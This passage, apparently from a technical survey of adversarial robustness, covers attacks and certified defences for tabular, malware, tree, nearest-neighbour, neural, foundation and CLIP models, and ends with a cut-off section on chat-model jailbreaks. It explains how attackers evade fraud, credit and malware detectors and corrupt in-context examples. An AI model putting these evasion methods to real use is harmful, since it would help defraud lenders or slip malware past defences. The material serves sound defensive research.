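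| Attacker's gain | Number of followers | Amount of the payment | Amount of the loan |
| Accuracy with all columns | 77.5% | 75.5% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy without the columns an attacker can change | 77.3% | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy of guessing | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

They estimated a price for each change. In the payments data, changing the type of device cost $0.10, the email domain $0.20 and the type of card $20. In the loan applications, prices ranged from $0.10 for applying on another weekday to $1,000 for a false level of education. No ordinary distance could express the price of raising a credit score, because each $10,000 halved the gap between the applicant's score and the maximum of 1. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore cost as much as moving from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first move is five times as large.

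The attack changes one column at a time and picks the change that shifts the classifier's score most per dollar. Against an undefended neural network on the payments data, it succeeded almost every time and made an average profit of $125. On HomeCredit the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000, but this counts the whole loan as profit, which is accurate only if the borrower never intends to repay.

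The simplest defence is to blank out every column that the attacker can change, which makes these attacks impossible. On TwitterBot this lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, so no other defence could do much better. On HomeCredit it lowered accuracy almost to the level of guessing.

For the other two datasets, Kireev and colleagues used adversarial training, which means training a model on records altered by an attack. An exact search takes thousands of queries per record, so during training they used a faster attack that searches a larger set of records. This attack treats categories as if they were continuous, so a payment can come half from an Android phone and half from an iPhone, at half the price of switching phones completely. The larger set contains every possible record the attacker can afford, as well as many impossible ones.

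Training against a fixed budget worked against attackers who kept to that budget, but had mixed results against profit-seeking ones. It helped on the payments data, although training for a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that blanking out the columns became the better option. It hardly helped on HomeCredit, and some settings made things worse. For example, profit-seeking attackers made more money from a network trained for a $4,000 budget than from an undefended one, probably because someone who stands to gain $500,000 will spend far more than $4,000, and the training included no attacks that expensive.

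Training against profit-seeking attackers improved resistance to both kinds of attacker. On HomeCredit, even training a network only against attackers seeking a $1 million profit reduced the attack success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend this training when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants.

This training depends on the defender's estimates of the attacker's costs. Underestimating them is safe, because a network that resists an attack at a low price also resists it at a higher one. If the estimates are too high, the training leaves out some attacks that attackers can afford. The training also assumes that attackers can't change how much they gain from a successful attack. When Kireev and colleagues let attackers increase a payment, at a cost of $1 for each extra dollar, the trained networks still did better than undefended ones,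 but stricter training no longer reliably reduced the number of successful attacks.

### Rows that could exist

Kireev and colleagues treated the columns that attackers could change as independent of each other. In many tables they are not, as in this invented loan application:

| Column | Value | What limits a change |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $12,000 | The applicant chooses it |
| Term | 36 months | The applicant chooses 36 or 60 |
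| Annual interest rate | 12% | Fixed: the lender sets it |
| Monthly instalment | $398.57 | Derived from the amount, term and rate |
| Accounts ever opened | 15 | Fixed: it records the past |
| Accounts open now | 8 | Related: it can't exceed the number ever opened |

An attack designed for images might lower the instalment by $40 without changing anything else. No real application could produce that row, because the instalment has to equal A × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ), where A is the amount borrowed, r is the monthly rate and n is the number of payments. An applicant who wants a lower instalment has to borrow less or repay over 60 months, which reduces the instalment to $266.93.

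Rules of this kind are called feature constraints. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) presents a benchmark built around them and assumes that a monitoring system rejects any row that breaks a rule. The attacker may not know all the columns, because a lender can calculate some internally after receiving the form.

| Dataset | Task | Rows | Columns | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | Detect botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
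| LCLD | Predict which loans will fail | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| Malware | Detect malicious programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |
| URL | Detect phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| WiDS | Predict survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different counts for the loan and hospital data. Some rules are simple inequalities. For example, a host name can't be longer than the web address containing it. Other rules are conditional. If an address contains "http", for instance, it must also contain a slash.

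TabularBench's attack combines two methods. One follows the gradient, with a penalty for breaking rules that come from the data and a step that moves the row back towards valid values. The other is a genetic search, like one of the attacks on text, and favours altered rows that fool the model, stay close to the original and break few rules. Both must keep the altered row within an L2 distance of 0.5 from the original. Simonetto and colleagues took this limit from image research because it was well established, and they note that nobody has checked the competing measures of imperceptibility for tables against human judgement.

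The credit data contains only approved loans, and the model predicts which borrowers will fail to repay. Simonetto and colleagues attacked only the loans that had failed, so accuracy in this table means the share of failed loans that a network flags.

| Network | Ordinary training: unaltered rows | Under attack | Adversarial training: unaltered rows | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
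| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |

With ordinary training, the five networks were almost equally accurate on unaltered rows, but their robust accuracy ranged from 0% to 53.6%. STG was by far the most robust, although it was the least accurate on unaltered rows. TabTransformer, the most accurate on those rows, failed under attack. On the phishing data, all five networks scored between 92.5% and 94.4% on unaltered addresses, but between 8.9% and 58.0% under attack.

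After adversarial training, TabNet predicted that practically every borrower would repay, which is correct for 79.9% of all loans but almost none of the failed ones. Its zeros therefore don't show that the attack was especially strong. Another version of TabNet, trained partly on synthetic rows, predicted that every borrower would default. It scored 100% under attack, although its accuracy over all loans was 20.1%. Robust accuracy on one class can't distinguish such a network from a good one, so it needs to be reported with a count of false alarms.

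Simonetto and colleagues also ran attacks that ignored the rules. Each of the five ordinary credit networks kept exactly the accuracy it had on unaltered rows, because the attacks produced invalid rows, and TabularBench counts an invalid row as a failed attack and restores the original. TabTransformer, for instance, scored 69.5%, compared with 7.9% under attacks that followed the rules, though the network itself was no more robust.

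Ignoring the rules in a test can make the weaker of two networks look stronger. On the phishing data, RLN scored 90.1% against the unconstrained attack and STG scored 59.6%. Against the attack constrained by the rules, RLN scored 10.8% and STG scored 58.0%.

### What a reviewer would notice

People do look at some records, since a loan officer may read an application and a fraud team may check unusual payments by hand. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) therefore keep the requirement that changes should be hard to notice. They point out that people spot an altered value in a short row more easily than altered pixels in a photograph, so tables need their own definition of "hard to notice".

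They propose seven properties. Three of them resemble the constraints on the loan application: certain columns must not change, values must stay within a possible range, and related columns, such as an age and an age group, must agree. The other four are numerical, and He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, use them to compare attacks:

- **Sparsity** is the number of columns that change.
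- **Proximity** is the distance between the two rows, usually in L2.
- **Deviation** is √((x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ), where V records how much each column varies and how the columns vary together.
- **Sensitivity** is the sum of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / sᵢ over the numerical columns, where sᵢ is the standard deviation of column i. A change in a column that hardly varies therefore counts for more.

Deviation can distinguish changes that score the same on the other three measures. For example, suppose a table's income and spending columns are each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. One attacker raises both by 1, while another raises income by 1 and lowers spending by 1. Both changes have a sparsity of 2, a proximity of 1.41 and a sensitivity of 2. But the first has a deviation of 1.03 and the second 4.47, because people who earn more usually spend more. With two columns and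 the common 5% cut-off, a deviation above 2.45 counts as an outlier.

The formula measures distance from the original row rather than from the centre of the data. It can therefore count a change as an outlier even when the change makes an odd record more typical, and so less suspicious to a reviewer.

The benchmark runs five attacks from image research against four kinds of model on 11 datasets. Three of the attacks limit the largest change to any column. They usually fooled the models, but their changes were easy to spot. On Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, nearly all the rows they produced were outliers, compared with 20% to 46% for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. He and colleagues concluded that DeepFool best balanced success and imperceptibility. The fifth attack, Carlini and Wagner's, made even smaller changes but often failed to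 fool the model.

None of these attacks preserves the relations between columns. Adult has eight category columns, such as marital status, which the software splits into 99 yes-or-no columns. Changing one category turns one "yes" into a "no" and one "no" into a "yes", so changing all eight would alter only 16 of the 99. One of the attacks, projected gradient descent, altered about half of the 99, so a typical row it produced could not describe a real person. He and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark treats all columns as equally important and leave the dependencies between columns to future work.

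Kireev and colleagues suggest combining imperceptibility and profit in one calculation, by reducing the attacker's gain by the expected loss from detection. How odd a record looks then matters only to the extent that a person or another program is checking. If an odd-looking record gives a reviewer a 60% chance of stopping the $200 payment, the thief's expected gain falls to $80, and the profit after paying $50 for the device falls to $30. At 80%, the thief loses $10 on average.

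### Working programs and their feature vectors

Malware detectors also classify rows of numbers. A program extracts features from a file, such as counts of its parts, and the classifier uses only those features. The attacker, however, has to change the file itself. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects the problem space and the set of feature vectors the feature space.

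For photographs the distinction hardly matters, because anyone with a list of pixel values can save it as a picture. Nobody can reliably turn a list of program features back into a program. Several programs may have the same features, and some lists of features match no program at all. Changing a program on purpose also tends to cause other changes, because a new part may need supporting parts before the program will run. If z is the program, T the attacker's changes, φ the extraction of features and x = φ(z), the result is:

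φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here δ is the change in features that the attacker wanted and η is the sum of the side effects. The attacker generally can't calculate η in advance, and it may help or hinder the attack.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that anyone who describes an attack on real objects should specify:

| Requirement | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | What the attacker can add, remove or edit | Additions only |
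| Preserved function | What the object must still do | The program gives the same outputs as before |
| Plausibility | What a person who inspects it must believe | The source code looks as if someone wrote it by hand |
| Resistance to preprocessing | Which automatic cleaning the change must survive | Image compression, noise filters, removal of unused code |

An altered program must keep its function, much as altered text must keep its meaning, but evaluators can check function by running the program. No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define the requirement by a set of tests. If there are too few tests, a program that no longer works properly may pass as a valid attack. Plausibility is harder to check automatically and often needs human experts.

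Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object is possible only if an attack on its feature vector is possible. Defenders can therefore rule out attacks on real objects by showing that no permitted vector fools the classifier, as long as the permitted vectors include every one that a real change could produce. A small distance limit doesn't guarantee that. In TabularBench, all five malware-detection networks kept between 93% and 97% accuracy under attack, even without adversarial training. But the attack could move the feature vector by at most 0.5, and a malware author may have no reason to keep the change small, so this is weak evidence that the networks would withstand real attackers.

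A successful attack on a feature vector proves little about a real object unless the attacker can produce any permitted vector by making valid changes to the object. That condition nearly holds for pixels.

### Detectors certified by design

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) drop the limit on size altogether. The victim of an attack doesn't look at a program's bytes, so the attacker can change as many as necessary while the program still works. They define the permitted set by the kinds of change that an attacker can make, however often the attacker repeats them. Write P ⪯ P′ if such changes can turn program P into program P′. A detector f that flags every score of at least t is robust if:

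for every P ⪯ P′: f(φ(P)) ≥ t implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ t

Under this definition, a program that the detector flags must stay flagged whatever the attacker does to it. The definition allows changes that make the detector flag a harmless program, because they don't help anyone hide malware.

A classifier is guaranteed this kind of robustness if the attacker cannot reduce any feature and the classifier is monotonic, which means that its score never falls when a feature rises. Every permitted change then leaves the score the same or raises it. For example, if the score is 2a + b and the threshold is 10, a program with a = 4 and b = 3 scores 11, and no increase in a or b can bring it below 10.

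Now suppose the designer subtracts a third feature, c, which is common in harmless programs. This may improve accuracy on ordinary files, but an attacker who can increase c can push the score below 10. A monotonic detector can't use such evidence that a program is harmless, which probably helps explain why an earlier monotonic detector lost a good deal of detection performance.

Finding suitable features is difficult. Attackers can alter almost every feature of a program at least in part, so defenders can't blank out everything an attacker can change, as they could for Twitter bots. Often, though, attackers can change a feature in only one direction. Adding material to a program can lower a proportion but never a count, so many commonly used features don't qualify. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand, whereas a standard set has several thousand. Their guarantee assumes an attacker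 without access to the program's source code, and defenders have to revise it if attackers learn to reduce any of the 40.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that, conversely, any detector that is robust in this sense can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier working on suitably transformed features. In principle, then, a designer who can find the right transformation loses nothing by requiring a monotonic classifier. Their second system, ERDALT, is designed to learn this transformation from examples of attacks. For example, if attackers can replace one component of a program with an equivalent, the count of the first component falls but the combined count of both stays the same, so ERDALT can learn to use the combined count. The guarantee holds only if the training examples cover every effect that the attackers' changes can have on the features. Gimenez and colleagues don't expect real training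 data to be that complete, so they describe ERDALT as empirically robust rather than certified.

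## How the kind of model changes what can be attacked and proved

The definitions so far depend only on the answers a model gives to a set of inputs, not on how it works them out. If a decision tree and a neural network give the same answer to every possible input, they are therefore equally robust. Researchers nevertheless study the robustness of trees, networks and other models separately.

Researchers define robustness differently for different kinds of model for two reasons. First, the kind of model determines which tests are informative, because an attack that works well on one kind can be useless on another, and a proof that takes seconds for one can be infeasible for another. Second, it determines what counts as an input. Some models read labelled examples or descriptions of the classes along with the item they classify, so someone can change the answer by altering those instead of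 the item.

### A margin that gradients miss

Suppose a lender's rule rejects applicants with a score of 0.50 or less and accepts everyone else. An applicant with a score of 0.47 is still rejected if the score changes by up to 0.03, but is accepted if it rises by more, so the exact safety margin is 0.03.

A gradient attack can't find this margin. At 0.47 a tiny change in the score doesn't affect the answer, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which way to move the score. An evaluator who used this attack with a budget of 0.05 would count the case as robust, even though a score of 0.51 is within the budget and changes the answer. Trying a few values in that range would have revealed the failure.

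For a linear model, the gradient gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. The model multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and chooses a label by whether the total is above or below zero. If an attacker may move every value by up to ε, the total can change by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With weights of 2 and −1 and a total of 0.6, the L∞ margin, the smallest ε that brings the total to zero, is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. In L2, the divisor is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so the margin is 0.6 / √5, or about 0.27. One gradient step of that size reaches the boundary, and the same arithmetic proves that no smaller step does. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) uses the same measure of the weights' size, called the dual norm, to give a formula for the worst-case error of linear models that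 predict a number.

### Trees that vote

A decision tree compares one column at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each column. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that these boxes make an exact check easy. A program measures the distance from the input to every box with a different answer, and the smallest distance is the margin. The time this takes is proportional to the size of the tree. The lender's rule is a tree with two leaves, and the method gives its margin of 0.03 without a gradient.

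Most practical systems combine many trees, as random forests and boosted trees do, and checking each tree separately is not enough to tell whether the combination is robust. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that vote. The trees compare the same number with thresholds of 10, 12 and 17. All three answer correctly when the number is 11, and the attacker may change it by up to 2. Lowering it to 10 or less makes the first tree wrong, and raising it above 12 makes the second wrong, but no single value does both. The third tree's threshold is out of reach. At least two trees are therefore always right, so the vote is robust even though the first two trees are not robust individually.

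A verifier therefore has to work out which failures can happen together, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that the problem is NP-complete by encoding 3-SAT in it. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three alternatives. They turned each clause into a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and minus the number of clauses if it is false. With 13 clauses, each tree outputs 1 or −13, so the total is 13 if every clause is true and −1 or less if any is false. A fast method that always finds an input with a positive total when one exists would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT.

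Many real ensembles can still be checked. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search for the closest adversarial example as a mixed integer program, a set of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. A solver then carries out the search. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver reports that the program has no solution, no adversarial example exists. However, the solver was still running after a day on one model, a set of 1,000 boosted trees trained to resist attack.

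Chen and colleagues sped up the check by using the fact that if every two boxes in a group overlap, the whole group shares a common point. A program can therefore build the possible combinations of leaves from pairs. With few columns, the exact check takes polynomial time. For larger problems, they stop early and accept a lower bound on the margin. On 200 boosted trees trained to read handwritten digits, this method certified 78% of test images against changes of 0.2 per pixel. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the mixed integer program.

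Calzavara and colleagues instead changed the model, requiring any two thresholds for the same column in different trees to be more than twice the attacker's budget apart. With a budget of 2, thresholds of 12 and 17 are allowed, but 10 and 12 are not. An attacker then can't move a column's value across thresholds in two trees, so attacks on different trees change different columns and don't interfere. A verifier can find the smallest successful attack on each tree, sort these attacks by size and check whether enough of them fit within the budget together to change the vote. Verification takes seconds, but the restriction on thresholds reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs.

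### Nearest neighbours

A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. It has no useful gradient, because its answer stays constant until another example becomes the closest.

*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) proposed an apparently exact attack, which moves the input in a straight line towards each example of another class and keeps the shortest move that changes the label. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that this move can be arbitrarily many times longer than the shortest possible one. For example, if the training examples are one of class A at (0, 0) and one of class B at (2, 0), the boundary between the classes is the vertical line halfway between them. From an input at (0, 3), moving straight towards the B example reaches the boundary after 1.80 units,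 but moving horizontally reaches it after 1.

The paper's method considers each example of another class in turn and finds the smallest change that brings the input closer to that example than to every example of the correct class. This is a convex problem that can be solved exactly in polynomial time. An MNIST digit leads to about 54,000 such problems, but simple bounds rule out nearly all of them, leaving an average of 2.5 to solve. The average margin was 1.491 in L2. Ten straight-line searches per digit gave 1.755, an overestimate of 18%.

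If the classifier takes a vote among k neighbours, every group of k training examples has its own region. With 60,000 examples and k = 3, there are about 36 trillion groups. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) used the same method for neighbours and trees, searching for the nearest region with a different answer, but found the exact search too slow for k above 1. With more neighbours, the gap between the upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from proofs widens. On a task with two digits, Wang and colleagues placed the average margin between 2.27 and 2.49 for one neighbour, but only between 2.18 and 3.79 for nine.

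### Masked gradients in neural networks

Neural networks usually have informative gradients, so gradient attacks became the standard test. But a network can lose its useful gradients without becoming more robust, which is called gradient masking. It then resembles the lender's rule, which has no gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that cause gradient masking by using operations with no usable gradient, adding randomness, or making the gradient too small or too large to use.

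Gradients can also become useless to an attacker by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined networks that read marks on ballot papers. After ordinary training, some were so confident that the computer rounded their outputs to exactly 1 and 0, which made the gradients zero. Attacks then failed, so the networks looked robust. Changing the loss that the attack tries to increase fixed this.

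An attack that doesn't use gradients can help check whether a model is as robust as it appears. A gradient attack with full access to a network has more information and should do at least as well, so *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists a stronger gradient attack as a sign of reliable gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared the two attacks on several neural networks and on kernel machines, which classify inputs by their similarity to training examples. The gradient attack was stronger on all of them except one kind of kernel machine, so the apparent robustness of that kind was suspect.

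Another check replaces the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied this check to a defence that compresses pictures before classifying them. The attack worked about as well as before, so the real gradient had provided little useful direction.

Passing such checks doesn't prove robustness. Researchers often use a list of five warning signs as a test, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample that passes it even though its robustness comes mainly from masked gradients.

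### Exact and relaxed proofs for networks

Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Some units may switch between these two states as the input varies within the permitted set. An exact verifier has to account for the combinations of states, and 50 such units can have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations. Chen and colleagues note that exact checking is NP-complete for these networks too.

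A relaxed verifier replaces each unit with a simpler range of possible outputs that includes all the real ones. A small example shows how much the choice of range matters. The input x lies between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The model picks the correct label if the two outputs add up to less than 1.5.

- **Exact check.** Only one unit can be active at a time, so the two outputs add up to at most 1. The lowest score is 0.5, and the input is safe.
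- **Interval bounds.** Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the method allows for both being 1 at once. Its lowest score is −0.5, and the proof fails.
- **Linear bounds.** The first output is never above (x + 1)/2 and the second is never above (1 − x)/2. These limits always add up to 1, so the lowest score is 0.5 and the proof succeeds.

The linear bounds succeed because they account for both units depending on the same x. In deep networks, they are usually also loose, but less so than interval bounds.

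Lipschitz bounds are a cruder alternative. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much a score can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the correct label's score is m above the next highest, an input change of size r can lower the first score by at most Lr and raise the second by at most Lr, so the answer stays the same for any change smaller than m / (2L). With m = 3 and L = 1, the certified distance is 1.5. A small L is hard to find. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid L, but ten layers that can each double a change give L = 1,024, which reduces the certified distance for m = 3 to about 0.0015. Designers who want useful certificates of this kind therefore have to constrain the layers during training.

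### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier, g, from an existing network, f, without using f's internals. To classify x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, passes them to f and returns the most common answer. The noise in every coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Suppose f answers "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. An attacker who moves x by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The certificate has to hold for every f that answers "cat" on a share p at x, so it has to cover the f for which that share falls fastest:

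1. The worst f answers "cat" at the points that become relatively rarest when the cloud moves. For bell-shaped noise, this depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
2. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.
3. After the move, the boundary is closer by the length of δ, and the share of "cat" answers is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
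4. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is therefore R = σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

The lender's rule is a worst f because its boundary is a single threshold. With σ = 0.05, a noisy copy of 0.47 stays at or below 0.50 with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73%. The certified radius is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, which equals the true margin. If f has a more complicated boundary, the true margin of g may be larger than the certified radius.

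In practice nobody knows p exactly. If f answers "cat" on 900 of 1,000 noisy copies, an evaluator can say with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same answer, the radius can't exceed about 1.23 at that confidence and noise level.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. If a developer deploys f instead because it needs a thousandth of the computation, the guarantee is lost, and f may still fail after a tiny change. The certificate also covers only L2 distance. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, a radius of 0.64 guarantees resistance to changes of just under 3 steps in every colour value, well short of the usual L∞ budget of 8. On a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the same radius doesn't cover a change of even one step in every value.

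### Labelled examples as part of the input

All these tests change only the item that the model classifies. Tabular foundation models need a wider definition of robustness. Developers train them once on a huge number of artificial tables. To use one on a new task, a user gives it a set of labelled rows, called the context, and the row to classify. The model predicts the missing label in a single pass, without further training.

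A model that learns from labelled examples in its context gives the answer f(x, C), where x is the input and C is the context. A definition of robustness has to specify who can change x and who can change C. An attacker has to interfere with training to corrupt an ordinary model's labelled examples, but anyone who controls the context can corrupt this model's examples at prediction time.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) first let the attacker change x but not the context. They tested two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on three TabularBench datasets, using that benchmark's rules, budget and two-part attack. The table shows the share of phishing addresses that each model flagged under the gradient part alone and under the combined attack.

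| Model | Unaltered | Gradient attack | Gradient attack and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG (neural network) | 93.3% | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| Random forest | 95.9% | Not applicable | 48.3% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 97.4% | Not applicable | 16.3% |
| TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |

TabICL ranks as the most robust model here under the gradient attack alone, but fourth when the search is added. Even with the search, the scores had not stabilized, because increasing the search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the robust accuracy of both foundation models on this dataset.

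The context also makes a new defence possible. Djilani and colleagues replaced rows in the context with versions altered by the attack, keeping the correct labels and the model's weights unchanged. They compared this with ordinary adversarial training, which adjusts the weights. Each figure is accuracy on the class of interest under the combined attack.

| Dataset and model | No defence | Weights adjusted | Context altered |
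|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabPFNv2 | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% |
| Loans, TabICL | 10.2% | 20.4% | 39.6% |
| Phishing, TabPFNv2 | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| Phishing, TabICL | 20.2% | 22.6% | 75.6% |
| Intensive care, TabPFNv2 | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% |
| Intensive care, TabICL | 30.5% | 32.2% | 54.7% |

Altering the context worked better every time, though the best specialised network did better on the loans, with 69.9%. The result also depended on the attack used to alter the rows. When Djilani and colleagues altered them with only the gradient attack, TabPFNv2 flagged 94.7% of phishing addresses under that attack but 25.9% under the combined attack, hardly better than with no defence.

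An attacker who doesn't know the context does less damage. Attacks prepared with the exact context cut TabPFNv2's accuracy on the loan data to 9.2%, compared with 46.0% for attacks prepared with a tenth of the context and 32.6% for attacks prepared with other rows from the same data. Knowing the exact context made much less difference on the intensive care data. A threat model for these systems has to specify how much of the context the attacker knows and whether the attacker can change it.

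### Noisy and corrupted context

Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, added random errors to the artificial tables they gave TabPFN as context. In one test they flipped up to 35% of the labels, and in another they added columns of random numbers, widening the table from 4 columns to 512. Neither change reduced the model's ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

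This measure tolerates random label errors. If 35% of labels flip at random, a case with a 90% chance of being positive appears positive 62% of the time, and a case with a 10% chance appears positive 38% of the time. The order stays the same, so a model could keep a perfect ranking even as its predicted probabilities move much closer to 50%. This helps a bank whose records contain random errors, but the result doesn't cover someone who chooses which labels to flip.

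In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) designed their corruptions around how each of three models, TabPFNv2, Mitra and TabICLv2, uses its context. TabPFNv2 and Mitra behave roughly as if they take a weighted vote among similar rows, while TabICLv2 behaves as if it compares the new row with the average of each class. On average across 24 datasets, flipping the labels of the most central rows lowered the three models' accuracy by 2.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Replacing values with their ranks, which keeps the order in each column but removes the scale, lowered accuracy by 8.0 points for TabPFNv2 and 10.1 for TabICLv2, but by only 0.4 for Mitra, which already converts values to something like ranks before using them.

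Bad examples harm any model that learns from them, so a loss of accuracy isn't enough by itself to show a weakness in a foundation model. For comparison, Biloš and colleagues trained ordinary models on the same corrupted rows. The two corruptions just described hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 substantially more than they hurt a small neural network. A third, which shrank the columns' main patterns and enlarged minor ones, lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy by 8.3 points, but the small neural network lost at least as much.

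The order of a table's columns carries no information, but it is part of the input, and rearranging the columns changed accuracy by up to 8 points. Mitra avoids this by treating the columns as an unordered set, which guarantees the same answer for every order, apart from rounding errors. There is therefore no need to search the possible orders for an attack.

### Class descriptions as inputs

Models that match images with text, such as CLIP, take written descriptions of the classes as input along with the picture. CLIP converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify a picture, a user writes a description of each class, and CLIP picks the description whose embedding is closest to the picture's. This makes CLIP a nearest-neighbour classifier whose stored examples are sentences.

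Rewording those sentences can change the answer even when the picture stays the same. In an example from *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026), CLIP labels a picture correctly when the descriptions begin "a photo of a" but confuses a dog and a frog when they begin "photograph of the". Such changes in wording can lower the accuracy of models like CLIP by more than 6%.

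They trace part of this fragility to a gap between the embeddings of pictures and those of sentences, which occupy separate regions. The gap runs at right angles to the differences within each region, so it adds the same amount to every squared distance between a picture and a description and doesn't affect which description is closest. But if rewording moves one description along the gap, its distance to every picture changes, and the wider the gap, the larger the change. Moving one set of embeddings towards the average of the other made many models' answers more stable without reducing their accuracy.

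The owner of the system usually writes the descriptions, so changes to them are more often natural variation than an attack. Even so, a robust accuracy measured by changing pixels applies only to the set of descriptions used, and so does a certificate for the picture.

### Comparing scores across kinds of model

Robust accuracy is hard to compare across kinds of model when each has been tested with a different attack. Using the same attack on every model doesn't solve this, since a gradient attack would give most tree ensembles a perfect score. It makes more sense to use the strongest test available for each model and treat the result as an upper bound, a lower bound or an exact value. One model is then demonstrably more robust than another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound for the same inputs, permitted set and criterion.

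Wang and colleagues' comparison on MNIST meets this standard. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, an attack reduced a neural network's accuracy to 18.3%, and a verifier certified none of its answers. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier had an exact robust accuracy of 72.9%. The tests differed, but a better attack could only lower the network's accuracy further and widen the gap. This advantage doesn't extend to harder tasks, because the nearest-neighbour classifier is too inaccurate on ordinary photographs.

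Kantchelian and colleagues' comparison only partly meets this standard. They measured how much they had to change handwritten 2s and 6s to fool seven models, and the tree ensembles needed the smallest changes under every distance measure. The solver found the exact minimum changes for the trees and the linear models, so on these digits the trees were easier to fool than the linear models. For the neural network and one kernel machine, they had only the smallest changes that a gradient search found. Even smaller changes might fool these two models, so the comparison doesn't prove that they are harder to fool than the trees.

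The loan data in the study by Djilani and colleagues shows how misleading a ceiling on robustness can be. Under the combined attack, the random forest kept 27.5% accuracy and came second of nine models. A forest has no gradients, so only the search half of the attack could work on it. When Djilani and colleagues tested the forest on loans they had altered to fool a neural network called VIME, its accuracy fell to 6.5%. Ranked by each model's lowest recorded score, the forest drops to fifth, behind both foundation models. STG stays first with 52.6%, although that figure is also only a ceiling.

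## Chat models, agents and game players: no original input to stay close to

Every permitted set described so far starts from a reference input, such as a photograph, a film review, a loan application or a working program. Someone who wants a chat model to explain how to build a weapon doesn't need a reference input. They can type anything, whether or not it resembles an earlier message.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the difference to what the right answer depends on. For an image classifier it depends on the picture, which is why researchers limit how far an attacker may change one. A chat model's developer, by contrast, wants instructions for building explosives never to appear, whatever the user writes. Safety in this sense is independent of the input. The two requirements look like this:

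Classifier: for every x′ in B(x): f(x′) = y

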